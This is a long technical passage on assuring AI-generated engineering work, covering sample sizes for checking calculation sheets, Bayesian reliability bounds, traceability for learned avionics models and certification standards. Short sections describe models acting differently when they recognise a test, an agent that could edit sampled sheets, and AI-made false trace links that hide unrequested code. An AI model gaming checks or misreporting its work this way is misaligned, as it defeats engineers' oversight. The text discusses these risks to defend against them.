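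The team has to choose the plan before it sees any results. If it planned to check 299 sheets and found one defect, it can't decide afterwards that one was allowed and still claim the 1% bound. One defect in 299 sheets supports a bound of about 1.6%. A plan that allows one defect needs 473 sheets to support 1%. Correcting the defective sheet doesn't help much, because the sample was meant to estimate the defect rate in the thousands of sheets that nobody opened.

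### Inspectors who miss defects

All these figures assume that the inspector finds every defect in the sheets they check. Measured human detection rates are often nearer half. If an inspector catches a share *s* of defects, the defect rate they observe is only *sp*, and the condition becomes:

(1 − sp)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

An inspector who catches half the defects needs 598 apparently clean sheets for the 1% bound instead of 299, and an AI reviewer that catches a third would need 898. For the 0.1% bound, the inspector needs 5,990, more than half the batch.

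The team also has to know *s*, the inspector's detection rate. If it plants 20 defects and the inspector finds ten, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 30%. At that rate, the team would have to inspect nearly 1,000 sheets to reach the 1% bound. Planting more defects narrows the range of plausible detection rates.

Planted defects also need to resemble the real ones. An inspector may find every wrong unit but never notice a missing load case. If the team plants only wrong units, it will measure a detection rate near 100%, and the inspector will still miss the omission in a sample of any size, even if every sheet leaves out the same load case. A larger sample can compensate for an inspector who sometimes misses a kind of defect, but not for one who always misses it.

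### Does the sample represent the work?

A random sample from the 10,000 finished sheets supports statistical claims about that batch, no matter how the generator produced them. Extending those claims to sheets the generator will write next month also requires assuming that the generator and the tasks stay the same.

Suppose the AI company updates its model after sheet 6,000. A random sample from the whole batch still supports a bound on the whole batch, but only about 120 of 300 sampled sheets would come from the new version. If all of those were clean, the bound for that version alone would be about 2.5%. Tan's framework ties any statistical guarantee to a fixed generator version and requires recalibration after a material change.

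A sample is not random if reviewers choose the sheets that are quickest to check, which may be the simplest, or the first 300 to arrive, which may all concern standard brackets. A program that picks sheet numbers at random takes a few minutes to write. Checking the sheets that the generator suggests can help find defects, but that sample is not reliable evidence about the rest.

The mix of tasks can matter more than the generator's average skill. Suppose the generator gets 0.1% of routine sheets wrong and 10% of sheets for unusual composite parts. If composites make up 5% of the batch, the overall error rate is about 0.6%. If they make up half of a later project, the rate would be about 5%, although the generator hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A program's reliability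 differs greatly from one user to another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Continued sampling can reveal a change in the defect rate, though slowly. If the team checks 20 sheets a week and the rate jumps to 5%, the week's sample has a 64% chance of including a defective sheet. An inspector who catches half the defects has a 40% chance of finding one that week.

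### Mistakes that come in groups

Independence between outputs matters when a team samples in groups or makes claims about future work. AI mistakes can easily come in groups, since a generator that misreads a company's standard load table may repeat the error on every sheet that uses it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and notes that different models tend to produce different types and patterns of bugs. The survey covers software, but if models also differ in the mistakes they make in calculation sheets, a clean sample from one model is poor evidence about another.

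Suppose the inspector picks 30 components and checks ten sheets for each. If the sheets for one component are always right or wrong together, the 300 sheets give no more information than 30 would. Finding no errors then supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent sheets would support.

Passing more tests can even lower confidence in a program. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled an assessor who is 75% confident before testing that a program fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and who wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. Every success adds confidence if the assessor is sure the tests are independent, but with some suspicion that successive results are correlated, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though every test passes. It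 falls because the tests may be easier than real use, or whatever judges the results may be missing failures, and a very long run of passes fits those explanations at least as well as it fits excellent software.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it finds the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which seeing a few failures leaves the assessor more confident than seeing none. For a team checking calculation sheets, planted defects can have some of the same effect. An inspector who finds no real defects but catches most of the planted ones has at least shown that the inspection can detect some defects.

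### Behaviour that depends on being checked

Sampling would be misleading if the generator worked more carefully on the sheets it expected someone to check. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers have measured it by having models classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. Leading models perform well above chance, though not perfectly, and some have written in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

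Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. Most research on this question examines whether models behave more safely when there are signs that they are being watched, and there is much less evidence on whether their routine engineering work becomes more accurate. A bigger problem may be that people tend to write requests carefully and attach the right documents in a trial, but may do neither on a busy project.

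Drawing the sample after the generator has finished avoids most of this difficulty, since the generator can't identify in advance which of 10,000 real sheets someone will open. The team should also lock the files before it draws the sample, because an agent that can see the list and edit the sheets could improve the chosen ones. A trial run before the project starts lacks this protection, so its results are weaker evidence.

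### Checking more where failure matters more

A random sample can estimate how common defects are, but it is a poor way to find a particular one. Suppose one sheet in a batch of 10,000 covers a fitting whose failure could bring down the aircraft. A sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that sheet. If the sheet contains an error, an inspector who catches half of defects has only a 1.5% overall chance of finding it. The team would have to sample 9,500 sheets to have a 95% chance of including that one.

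The team can instead divide the batch by the harm that a wrong sheet could cause.

| If the part fails | Sheets | Checked | Claim if the inspector finds no defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft could be lost | 100 | 100 | Someone has checked every sheet |
| Safety margins shrink | 900 | 299 | Defect rate below 1% |
| Little effect on safety | 9,000 | 299 | Defect rate below 1% |

This takes 698 checks. A plain random sample of the same size would include about seven of the 100 most critical sheets. The two 1% claims still depend on the inspector missing nothing. An inspector who catches half of all defects would miss about half of those in the critical group. But with only 100 critical sheets, the team has time for a second engineer to redo each calculation by a different method.

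An error in sorting the sheets can matter more than an error in sampling them. If the generator labels a critical fitting as a cabin trim clip, its sheet joins the group of 9,000 and probably goes unread. It is safer to take the classification from the aircraft's existing safety assessment, which shows what depends on each part.

### Releasing only high-scoring outputs

A team can also sort sheets by how likely they are to be right. It might score each sheet on automatic tests, agreement with a second calculation, and whether the generator gives the same answer when run again. A gate then releases sheets that score above a threshold and sends the rest to an engineer.

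To learn how well a score predicts whether a sheet is defective, the team must calibrate the gate by scoring a random sample of sheets, having trusted experts check the same sheets, and comparing the results. Tan requires, at a stated confidence, that the share of defective sheets among those released be below a target and that the gate release at least a minimum share of all sheets. The second condition rules out a gate that meets the first by releasing nothing.

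Suppose the gate releases 60% of sheets and the team wants the 1% bound for those. It needs 299 released sheets that experts have found sound, so it has to score about 500 in total. If the gate then performs as expected, 6,000 of the 10,000 sheets go out unread and engineers check the other 4,000. At half an hour each, those checks take 2,000 hours, which is 3,000 fewer than checking every sheet.

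The team must fix the threshold before looking at the sheets it uses to prove the bound. Trying 20 thresholds on the same 500 sheets and keeping the one with no visible defects amounts to sampling until something passes. Some calibration methods correct for trying several thresholds, but they need more data.

Other methods produce a set of possible answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) distinguishes three ways to assess an AI agent's answer: marking it right or wrong, giving it a score, or producing a set of candidates with a guarantee that the set contains the truth. Conformal calibration uses examples with known answers to determine how large the sets must be for, say, 95% of them to contain a correct answer. That 95% applies to all sheets together, so the error rate can exceed 5% if only the sheets with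 a single candidate are released. For example, if 60% of sheets have a single candidate and all the sets without a correct answer are among them, 5 in every 60 released sheets are wrong, or about 8%.

Tan's conditions for a calibrated gate also include a declared population of similar tasks, trusted reference labels, and monitoring for changes in the population. Routine fastener calculations could meet these conditions. A single analysis of a new landing gear has no population of similar analyses to sample, and Tan allows no statistical claim in that case. The gate is still a proposal in this setting, since Tan's case study, on the structure of a wing spar, did not use one.

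### Using earlier evidence cautiously

A team usually knows something relevant before it samples, such as that the generator did well on a previous project or that another tool has already checked the arithmetic. Bayesian methods represent this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible defect rates, and update it as results arrive. They give the probability that the defect rate is acceptable, but this can depend heavily on the prior.

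Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few probabilities they can defend, then uses the worst prior consistent with them. Suppose earlier evidence makes the team 75% confident that at most 0.1% of sheets are defective. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. In the worst case, the 75% all sits at exactly 0.1% and the remaining 25% sits just above 1%. After *n* clean sheets, the probability of an acceptable rate is at least:

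0.75 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at *n* = 204, so the earlier evidence cuts the 299 checks by about a third. A team that could justify only 50% confidence would need 326 checks.

An assessor who specifies prior beliefs only partly, and assumes the worst about the rest, can need far more failure-free test demands. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the example of a program that must handle its next 46 demands correctly with 99% probability. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. Suppose the assessor keeps only three facts from that prior: how much probability it assigns to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one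 in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those facts requires 46,861 demands.

The tenfold difference arises because the worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a single failure rate, about one in 4,200 demands. A program with that rate could pass thousands of tests and still fail soon afterwards. The uniform prior spreads its weight over much higher failure rates too, and the first few hundred tests eliminate most of those.

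If the program fails once during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. If the assessor has stated only a single dividing line between good and bad failure rates, the guaranteed probability of future success after one failure is zero, however many tests the program passes. Salako and Muhammad argue that this accurately reflects how little the assessor was prepared to claim. A team using the method therefore needs to think about its prior before testing begins.

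Past success with a method supports a weaker prior than engineers may expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has worked on all *n* previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will work on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%. The calculation assumes the next project is similar to the previous ones, which is doubtful if the AI company has replaced the model in between.

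### One failure in a billion hours

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3/λ. Showing a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure associated with catastrophic failures of aircraft, at a 95% confidence level would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours. A thousand test rigs running day and night would need about 342 years.

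Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, set out this limit. Butler and Finelli took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian argument to show that an observer who starts with no beliefs about a system and sees it run for a billion hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another billion.

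Littlewood and Strigini show why fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, which limits how far a developer can extrapolate the improvement towards the required reliability. In one command-and-control system, testers took nearly twelve times as long to reach the 130th failure as the 40th, but the mean time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

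Redundancy doesn't avoid the limit either. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the real rate of joint failure could be a thousand times higher, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Faster testing helps with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours takes only about 16 days. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed takes about as long as using it in flight.

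Testing can often demonstrate less extreme targets. An emergency shutdown system that may fail on at most one demand in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which takes 500 hours if each simulated demand lasts a minute. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the standard for industrial equipment, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is practical in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

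Sampling the calculation sheets can't establish even that fewer than one in a million is defective. That would require checking about three million sheets and finding no defects, and the project has only 10,000. If a part needs that much confidence, the engineers have to get it by checking the part's own sheet with methods that rarely miss an error, or by designing the aircraft so that an error in one sheet can't cause a crash.

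## What happens to requirements traceability when behaviour is learned from data?

Sampling can show how often a generator makes mistakes, but not whether the finished product does everything it should and nothing else. Engineers use traceability to check that. They follow recorded links down from a requirement to see whether anyone implemented and tested it, and up from a line of code to see whether anyone asked for it.

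### One requirement in ordinary software

The records for the altitude-hold routine might look like this (the labels and values are illustrative):

| Record | Content | Links up to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement S-4 | One faulty altitude source must not put the aeroplane into a dive | The hazard analysis |
| High-level requirement H-12 | Disconnect the autopilot and warn the crew if the two sources differ by more than 200 feet for longer than one second | S-4 |
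| Low-level requirement L-31 | Read both sources 20 times a second, count consecutive readings that differ by more than 200 feet, and disconnect at the 22nd | H-12 |
| Source code | 14 lines of the comparison routine | L-31 |
| Tests | 21 differing readings, then agreement: stay connected. 22 differing readings: disconnect | H-12 and L-31 |

A high-level requirement states what the software must do. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it without further information. Suppose a high-level requirement says that the autopilot must disconnect when a disagreement between readings has lasted longer than one second. If readings are taken every 0.05 seconds, the low-level requirement L-31 can say "disconnect at the 22nd disagreeing reading", because the 22nd comes 1.05 seconds after the first. Each step is small enough for a person to judge. If L-31 said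 "disconnect at the 20th", a reviewer could work out that the autopilot would disconnect after 0.95 seconds, which is too early.

Suppose the code also has a line that silences the crew warning below 500 feet. An engineer who traces that line upwards finds no requirement for it. The developer can delete the line or write a new requirement to cover it. DO-178C calls such a requirement a derived requirement, and the developer has to pass it to the safety engineers because nobody considered it in the hazard analysis. The safety engineers would probably reject this one, since a crew close to the ground needs the warning most.

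A link records only that somebody believes two items are related. Somebody else still has to check that the belief is true.

### Where the chain breaks

If a neural network replaces the routine, S-4 and H-12 can stay, and the team can still test the network against them. But nobody can write L-31. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety describes the links between levels as "broken" for learned systems. Designers can't derive requirements that directly describe the network, because training produced it. The learned algorithm in effect replaces the low-level requirements, and it may consist of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic.

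An engineer looking for the weights that produce the 200-foot threshold would probably find it spread over many of them. Changing one weight usually shifts the output slightly for many inputs, including some where the altitude sources agree. Setting a weight to zero may have no visible effect.

Part of the specification is now in the training data. Suppose the developers train the network on 50,000 recordings, each labelled "disconnect" or "stay connected". The labels specify the network's behaviour in much more detail than H-12 does, and some may contradict it, for instance if the labeller was lenient about turbulence. In situations that none of the recordings cover, the network behaves in whatever way training happened to produce, which no engineer chose or approved.

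Unrequested behaviour is also harder to find. Suppose most of the recorded disagreements happened in icing conditions, and the network also receives the outside air temperature. The network might learn to disconnect more readily in the cold. In ordinary code, somebody would have to write a line that used the temperature, and an upward trace would show that the line had no matching requirement. In the network, every weight traces back to the same training run, so no weight stands out as unrequested.

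The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, usually called the statement of concerns, examined whether existing aviation standards suit machine learning. SAE International published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), and EUROCAE published it as ER-022. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the committee concluded that traditional assurance methods cannot give enough confidence by themselves. The committee's concerns include the quality of training data, unintended behaviour, behaviour that designers can't explain, and the difficulty of capturing and tracing requirements when data define the model.

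The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast learned models with conventional software, which people design for other people to read and whose source code traces to functional requirements. In a learned model, a machine develops the low-level design, which does not trace directly to what the function is for.

The problem also arises outside aviation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, reports that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which makes hazard analysis very difficult.

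Engineers can still trace part of the system by conventional methods, because the program that runs the network on the aircraft's computer is ordinary software. But the FAA points out that they can trace it only as far as the definition of the network. They can show that the computer multiplies and adds the right weights, but this doesn't show whether those weights produce the right behaviour.

### The ACAS Xu networks

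ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft on how to avoid mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculate the best advisories in advance and store them in a large table. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) explains that a table this size is hard to store on certified avionics hardware. Researchers have therefore tried to compress it with neural networks.

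The best-known attempt appears in *Reluplex*, a 2017 paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues about a tool for proving properties of neural networks. They tested the tool on a prototype in which 45 networks, needing less than 3 megabytes in total, replaced a table of about 2 gigabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

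A network of that shape has 13,305 weights and other learned numbers, or about 600,000 across all 45 networks. That is tiny by current standards, but traceability is already completely lost. An engineer can look up a particular encounter in the table and find its scores, whereas the network uses the same 13,305 numbers to produce the scores for every encounter.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tried to prove each for whole networks rather than trace individual weights. The neurons in these networks pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, so each neuron is in one of two states. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Their tool treats the network as a set of linear constraints and searches for an input that violates the property, considering a neuron's two states separately only when it has to. If the tool establishes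 that no such input exists, the property holds for every input it covers.

One property concerns an aircraft straight ahead and flying towards the drone. It requires that the network not issue "clear of conflict", and the tool proved it for all the networks it was meant to cover. A proof like this is much stronger than a test, but the property itself asks for very little:

| Condition | Values covered | Share of the network's range |
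|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 0.49% |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 0.06 radians of straight ahead | 1.9% |
| Its heading | Within about 0.04 radians of head-on, on one side | 0.66% |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second | 20% |
| Other aircraft's speed | At least 960 feet per second | 20% |

These shares multiply to about one part in 40 million of the possible inputs. That figure overstates the gap in coverage, because most other encounters are less dangerous and some of the other properties cover more of them. But even inside the region, the property rules out only one of the five advisories, so a network that always advised a strong turn into the other aircraft's path would satisfy it. The property also concerns a single advisory, while avoiding a collision usually depends on a series of them.

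The tool found counterexamples to some properties and ran out of time on others, including one that covered nearly all encounters with a large vertical separation. Even if it had proved all ten, the proofs would only have linked ten requirements to the networks. They would not have revealed behaviour that nobody had thought to write a property about.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, when some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took hours. Later tools can settle most of those properties in seconds or minutes. In an annual competition held since 2020, tools have handled image networks with millions of weights, but the properties they check are usually narrow, for example that slightly changing the pixels of one particular picture does not change the answer. Nobody knows how to write "recognise every runway" as a formula about pixels, so for a camera system the missing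 specification is now at least as much of an obstacle as computing power.

Werner and colleagues note that neural networks alone don't reproduce the ACAS X data exactly. They describe a hybrid called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. A hybrid can, for example, store the original table entry wherever the network would give a different advisory. Each table entry then traces to a correct output, even though nobody can trace it to particular weights. This approach needs a complete table to start from, which a network that finds runways in camera images doesn't have.

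### Tracing to data and operating conditions

EASA proposes a replacement for traceability inside the model as part of what it calls learning assurance. It defines learning assurance as planned and systematic action to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements, handle inputs it has not seen before, and remain reliable when conditions vary.

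Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. EASA's version is a W, or two Vs in a row. The first runs from requirements through data collection and training to verification of the trained model. In the second, engineers put the model onto the aircraft's computer and verify the result. The second V is needed because developers usually train the model on powerful computers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that moving it to avionics hardware can subtly change its output.

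For a learned model that finds the runway in camera images, the links might run as follows (the values are illustrative):

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions of the whole system | Landings by day or night, visibility at least 1,500 metres |
| Operational design domain of the model | The same conditions, plus limits on image brightness and on blur from vibration |
| Data requirements | At least 500 night images with blur, runway edges marked to within three pixels |
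| Data sets | Each image's origin, who labelled it, and whether it is for training, validation or testing |
| Trained model | One file of weights, with the data and settings that produced it |
| Test result | Error rate on night images that played no part in training |

EASA asks developers to trace the model's operating conditions to those of the whole system. It also requires them to specify how accurate and complete the data must be, where the data must come from, how they must be labelled, and how independent the training and test sets must be. Experts on the system then review whether the listed conditions and ranges are complete and correct.

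These records are useful when something goes wrong. If the model misses runways at dusk, engineers can check whether anyone required dusk images, whether the data included them and whether the labels were right. If a supplier admits to a batch of bad labels, engineers can find every model trained on it. But the links only go as far as the model as a whole, so engineers can't use them to find out which images the model learned from to find runways at night, or where in the model that ability is.

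This means that changes to a learned model require more retesting. If somebody edits L-31, the team can retest just the 14 lines that implement it and whatever depends on them. But retraining the runway model to improve it at dusk may change any weight and may make the model worse in fog, so the team has to treat every requirement as affected. The FAA therefore expects developers to put each new version through safety assurance, which limits how often they can update a model.

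Developers also have little guidance on how to make the links. Werner and colleagues call traceability between the system's operating conditions, the model's conditions and the networks themselves a key remaining challenge, because EASA sets objectives without specifying methods. They propose tables for defining the conditions at each level. In their own collision-avoidance case study, they used the tables to define conditions in more detail than earlier work had. They acknowledge that the method covers only some of EASA's objectives and isn't enough for a complete assurance case.

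### What the regulators will accept

The same joint committee is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The standard introduces the machine learning constituent, meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers assure the constituent as a single unit. They trace requirements down to it, manage the data and training inside it, and use the existing standards for the software and hardware that implement it.

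The first edition covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to Level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first SAE ballot received about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

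EASA's guidance has similar limits. Its concept paper and proposed specifications do not restore links from requirements to individual weights, and EASA acknowledges that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements. Under Issue 2 of the concept paper, from March 2024, EASA will at first accept no learned components at Levels A or B. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA says comments on it closed on 12 August 2026. EASA proposed the specifications (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as the first step in a rulemaking task.

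The FAA has preferred to start with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. In it, a small neural network replaced a slow calculation that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is Level D because it only gives advice. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing how this evidence could show compliance.

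Level D was also a sensible place to start because the assurance argument there doesn't depend on the program's internal design, which means the missing links inside a network matter least. From Level C upwards, the argument does depend on that design, so ED-324 will need a substitute for the low-level requirements that a network lacks. The committee hasn't agreed on one for Levels A and B, so the altitude-hold routine, which is Level A software, has no agreed route to approval as a neural network.

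The FAA also has doubts about ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of each model:

- how closely its output matches the expected output
- what it does inside and outside its declared operating conditions
- its expected error on new inputs
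- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs

This disagreement affects what a trace link would connect. Under EASA's approach, many of the links lead from requirements to data and training, while under the FAA's they lead to measurements of the finished model. Measurements seem to be better evidence for any behaviour that somebody has thought to measure, because good data don't guarantee a good model. Data records are more helpful for working out why a measurement came out badly. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, mostly want the two authorities to agree so that companies don't have to certify everything twice.

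### Can interpretability restore the links?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network's internal parts produce its output. If it succeeded completely, an engineer could point to a group of neurons and show that they compare the two altitudes, which would be close to having L-31 back.

Researchers have come close to this for very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network represented the numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometry. The researchers confirmed this by showing that the network failed when they removed parts of the calculation. But they were studying a single mathematical function that they already understood.

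Larger networks are much harder to explain. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their method for tracing a large language model's computations gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Methods may well have improved since, and an aviation network would be far smaller than a language model. But traceability requires more than explaining selected examples.

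To use a group of neurons as the equivalent of L-31, an engineer would have to show that the group detects disagreements for every permitted input, and that no other part of the network overrides it. That might be possible for a small network, perhaps with a verification tool. The engineer would also have to show that the remaining neurons do nothing that wasn't requested. This would require explaining all of them, because an explanation of 95% of the network's behaviour could leave out the part that makes it disconnect in the cold.

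Interpretability is currently more useful for finding particular faults. A heatmap shows which parts of an image most influenced a network's answer. If the runway detector depends heavily on a car park beside the runway, a heatmap may reveal this, and engineers can add images of runways without car parks. Designers can also split a function into several small networks, such as one that finds the runway's edges and another that estimates distance. Each network then has its own requirements and tests, so requirements can be traced one level further down. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA expects additional safety measures around a model when nobody can explain enough of it.

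### Links for AI-written code

When a generator writes ordinary code, the whole traceability chain can exist. L-31 can link to 14 readable lines, and those lines can link to tests. But an AI agent may write the low-level requirement, the code, the tests and the links in one session. If it misreads H-12, the same error can appear in both the links and the tests.

Suppose another requirement, H-13, is that the autopilot must disconnect within half a second if an altitude source stops sending data. The generator links H-13 to the comparison routine, which seems reasonable because the routine deals with failed sources. It also links H-13 to a test called "source failure", in which one source suddenly reports zero feet, and sets the test to expect a disconnection after 1.05 seconds. The test passes, but in the real aircraft the software keeps using the last altitude it received when a source stops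 sending data. In level flight that altitude would still agree with the other source's, so the autopilot would stay connected.

An auditor who checks whether H-13 has code and a passing test will find both. A traceability report will show 100% of requirements covered. To discover the mistake, somebody has to open the test, compare it with the wording of H-13, and know what the software does when data stop arriving.

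False links can also hide unrequested code. If somebody asks the generator to trace every line to a requirement, it may cite H-12 for the line that silences the warning, because both concern crew warnings. The line then no longer appears in the list of untraced code, so nobody labels it as derived and the safety engineers never see it. Leaving the line untraced would have been safer, because somebody would have investigated it.

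Measured results for AI-made links are encouraging, but many links could still be wrong. In 2025 Niu, Pan and colleagues described TVR, a system that uses a language model to check and complete links between two levels of automotive requirements. They reported that it judged existing links with about 99% accuracy, but that only about 85% of the missing links it recovered were correct. At that rate, a project that accepted 200 recovered links would have about 30 false ones. Those links were between English texts, and linking a requirement to code may be harder because the system also has to understand what the code does. A model may also be too lenient when checking its own links, as GPT-5.3 Codex was with its own Verus specifications.

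An audit that samples only a few traceability links can easily miss the false ones, especially if the auditor doesn't recognise every false link they see. A small sample of calculation sheets can miss defective sheets in the same way.

Some false links are easy to expose automatically. A program can disable the code at one end of a link and run the tests at the other. If the tests still pass, either the link is false or the tests are too weak to support it. This check would catch a link to unrelated code, but it would miss the mistake with H-13. The "source failure" test doesn't test what H-13 requires, but it does depend on the comparison routine, so it would fail if the routine were disabled.

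For H-13, it would help more to have an engineer who hasn't seen the code write a test from the requirement alone. That engineer would probably stop the data from one source and wait half a second, and the autopilot would stay connected. Writing tests this way for every requirement would be slow, so a team might do it only for those that came from the hazard analysis. The team could also have a person read every derived requirement and every link that the generator changed after being told to close a gap.

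## How are the methods combined for a whole design?

Traceability records connect the artefacts in a design, but different artefacts need different kinds of evidence. For example, showing that a physical part is strong enough takes a drawing, calculations, and judgements about whether the calculations are the right ones. In an October 2026 study, Tan carried out a complete structural analysis of a segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing.

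The aluminium segment is 2.4 metres long, fixed at one end and loaded up or down at the other. Two flat flanges run along its top and bottom, joined by an upright plate called the web. The web has four holes to save weight and three stiffeners for support. Tan wanted to know whether the spar would buckle, and whether the stress would stay below the yield stress, above which the metal bends permanently.

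### Seventeen units of work

Tan divided the analysis into 17 units and gave each its own arrangement for using AI or leaving it out.

| Arrangement | Units | Example from the study | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check: a checker accepts or rejects what AI produces | 1 | The CAD program | Everything accepted meets the specification, if the checker is sound |
| Calibrated statistical gate: a tested scoring rule releases the artefacts most likely to be right | 0 | None | A limited error rate among released artefacts, for one population of tasks and one generator version |
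| Human judgement on an AI draft | 4 | The acceptance criteria | An authorised person accepted the draft and recorded why |
| Human judgement with AI advice | 6 | Whether the analysis is adequate | An authorised person made the decision |
| Retained conventional tool | 6 | The stress calculation | No AI output replaced the tool's |
| No AI | 0 | None | AI contributed nothing |

To choose an arrangement, Tan first asks whether a conventional tool already does the job, and keeps it if AI would add nothing useful. If AI can help but isn't allowed to produce the finished item, a person produces it with AI advice. If AI is allowed to produce the item, Tan uses a deterministic check if one has already been written. If not, Tan uses a calibrated gate, or leaves acceptance to a person if there is no such gate.

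That last rule made a large difference when Tan applied the scheme to the records of an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026. Some checks labelled in those records as formal or statistical verification were, on the surviving evidence, unrecorded human judgements. None of the 22 items that Tan audited qualified as a deterministic check, and none had all the evidence its arrangement required. The earlier engineering may still have been correct, but nobody could show that from the records.

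### Why the guarantees don't form a scale

Tan argues against ranking the arrangements, with the deterministic check at the top and human judgement somewhere below, because their guarantees are about different things. A sound check establishes a fact about one artefact, while a calibrated gate limits an error rate across many. Human acceptance establishes who made the decision, but not how likely it is to be right. Keeping a conventional tool, or keeping AI out, shows only which work AI didn't do.

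A sound check can also cover very little. A proof that four holes are in the right places isn't obviously better or worse than an experienced engineer's opinion that the whole spar suits its load. Two arrangements are comparable only when they use the same specification, and then no statistical gate can have a lower false acceptance rate than a sound check.

For the same reason, nobody can combine the guarantees into a score for the whole analysis. If all 17 units were independent and each had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 84%. But a recorded human decision comes with no such percentage, so this calculation isn't possible.

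For work that recurs, Tan does give a way to compare a gated AI process with the process it replaces. The gain in the share of correct results is:

gain = a(e − f − g + h)

Here *a* is the share of AI artefacts that the gate releases, *e* is the old process's error rate on the same tasks, and *f* is the false acceptance rate. Of the released artefacts, *g* is the share that meet the specification but not the requirement, and *h* is the share that break the specification but meet the requirement.

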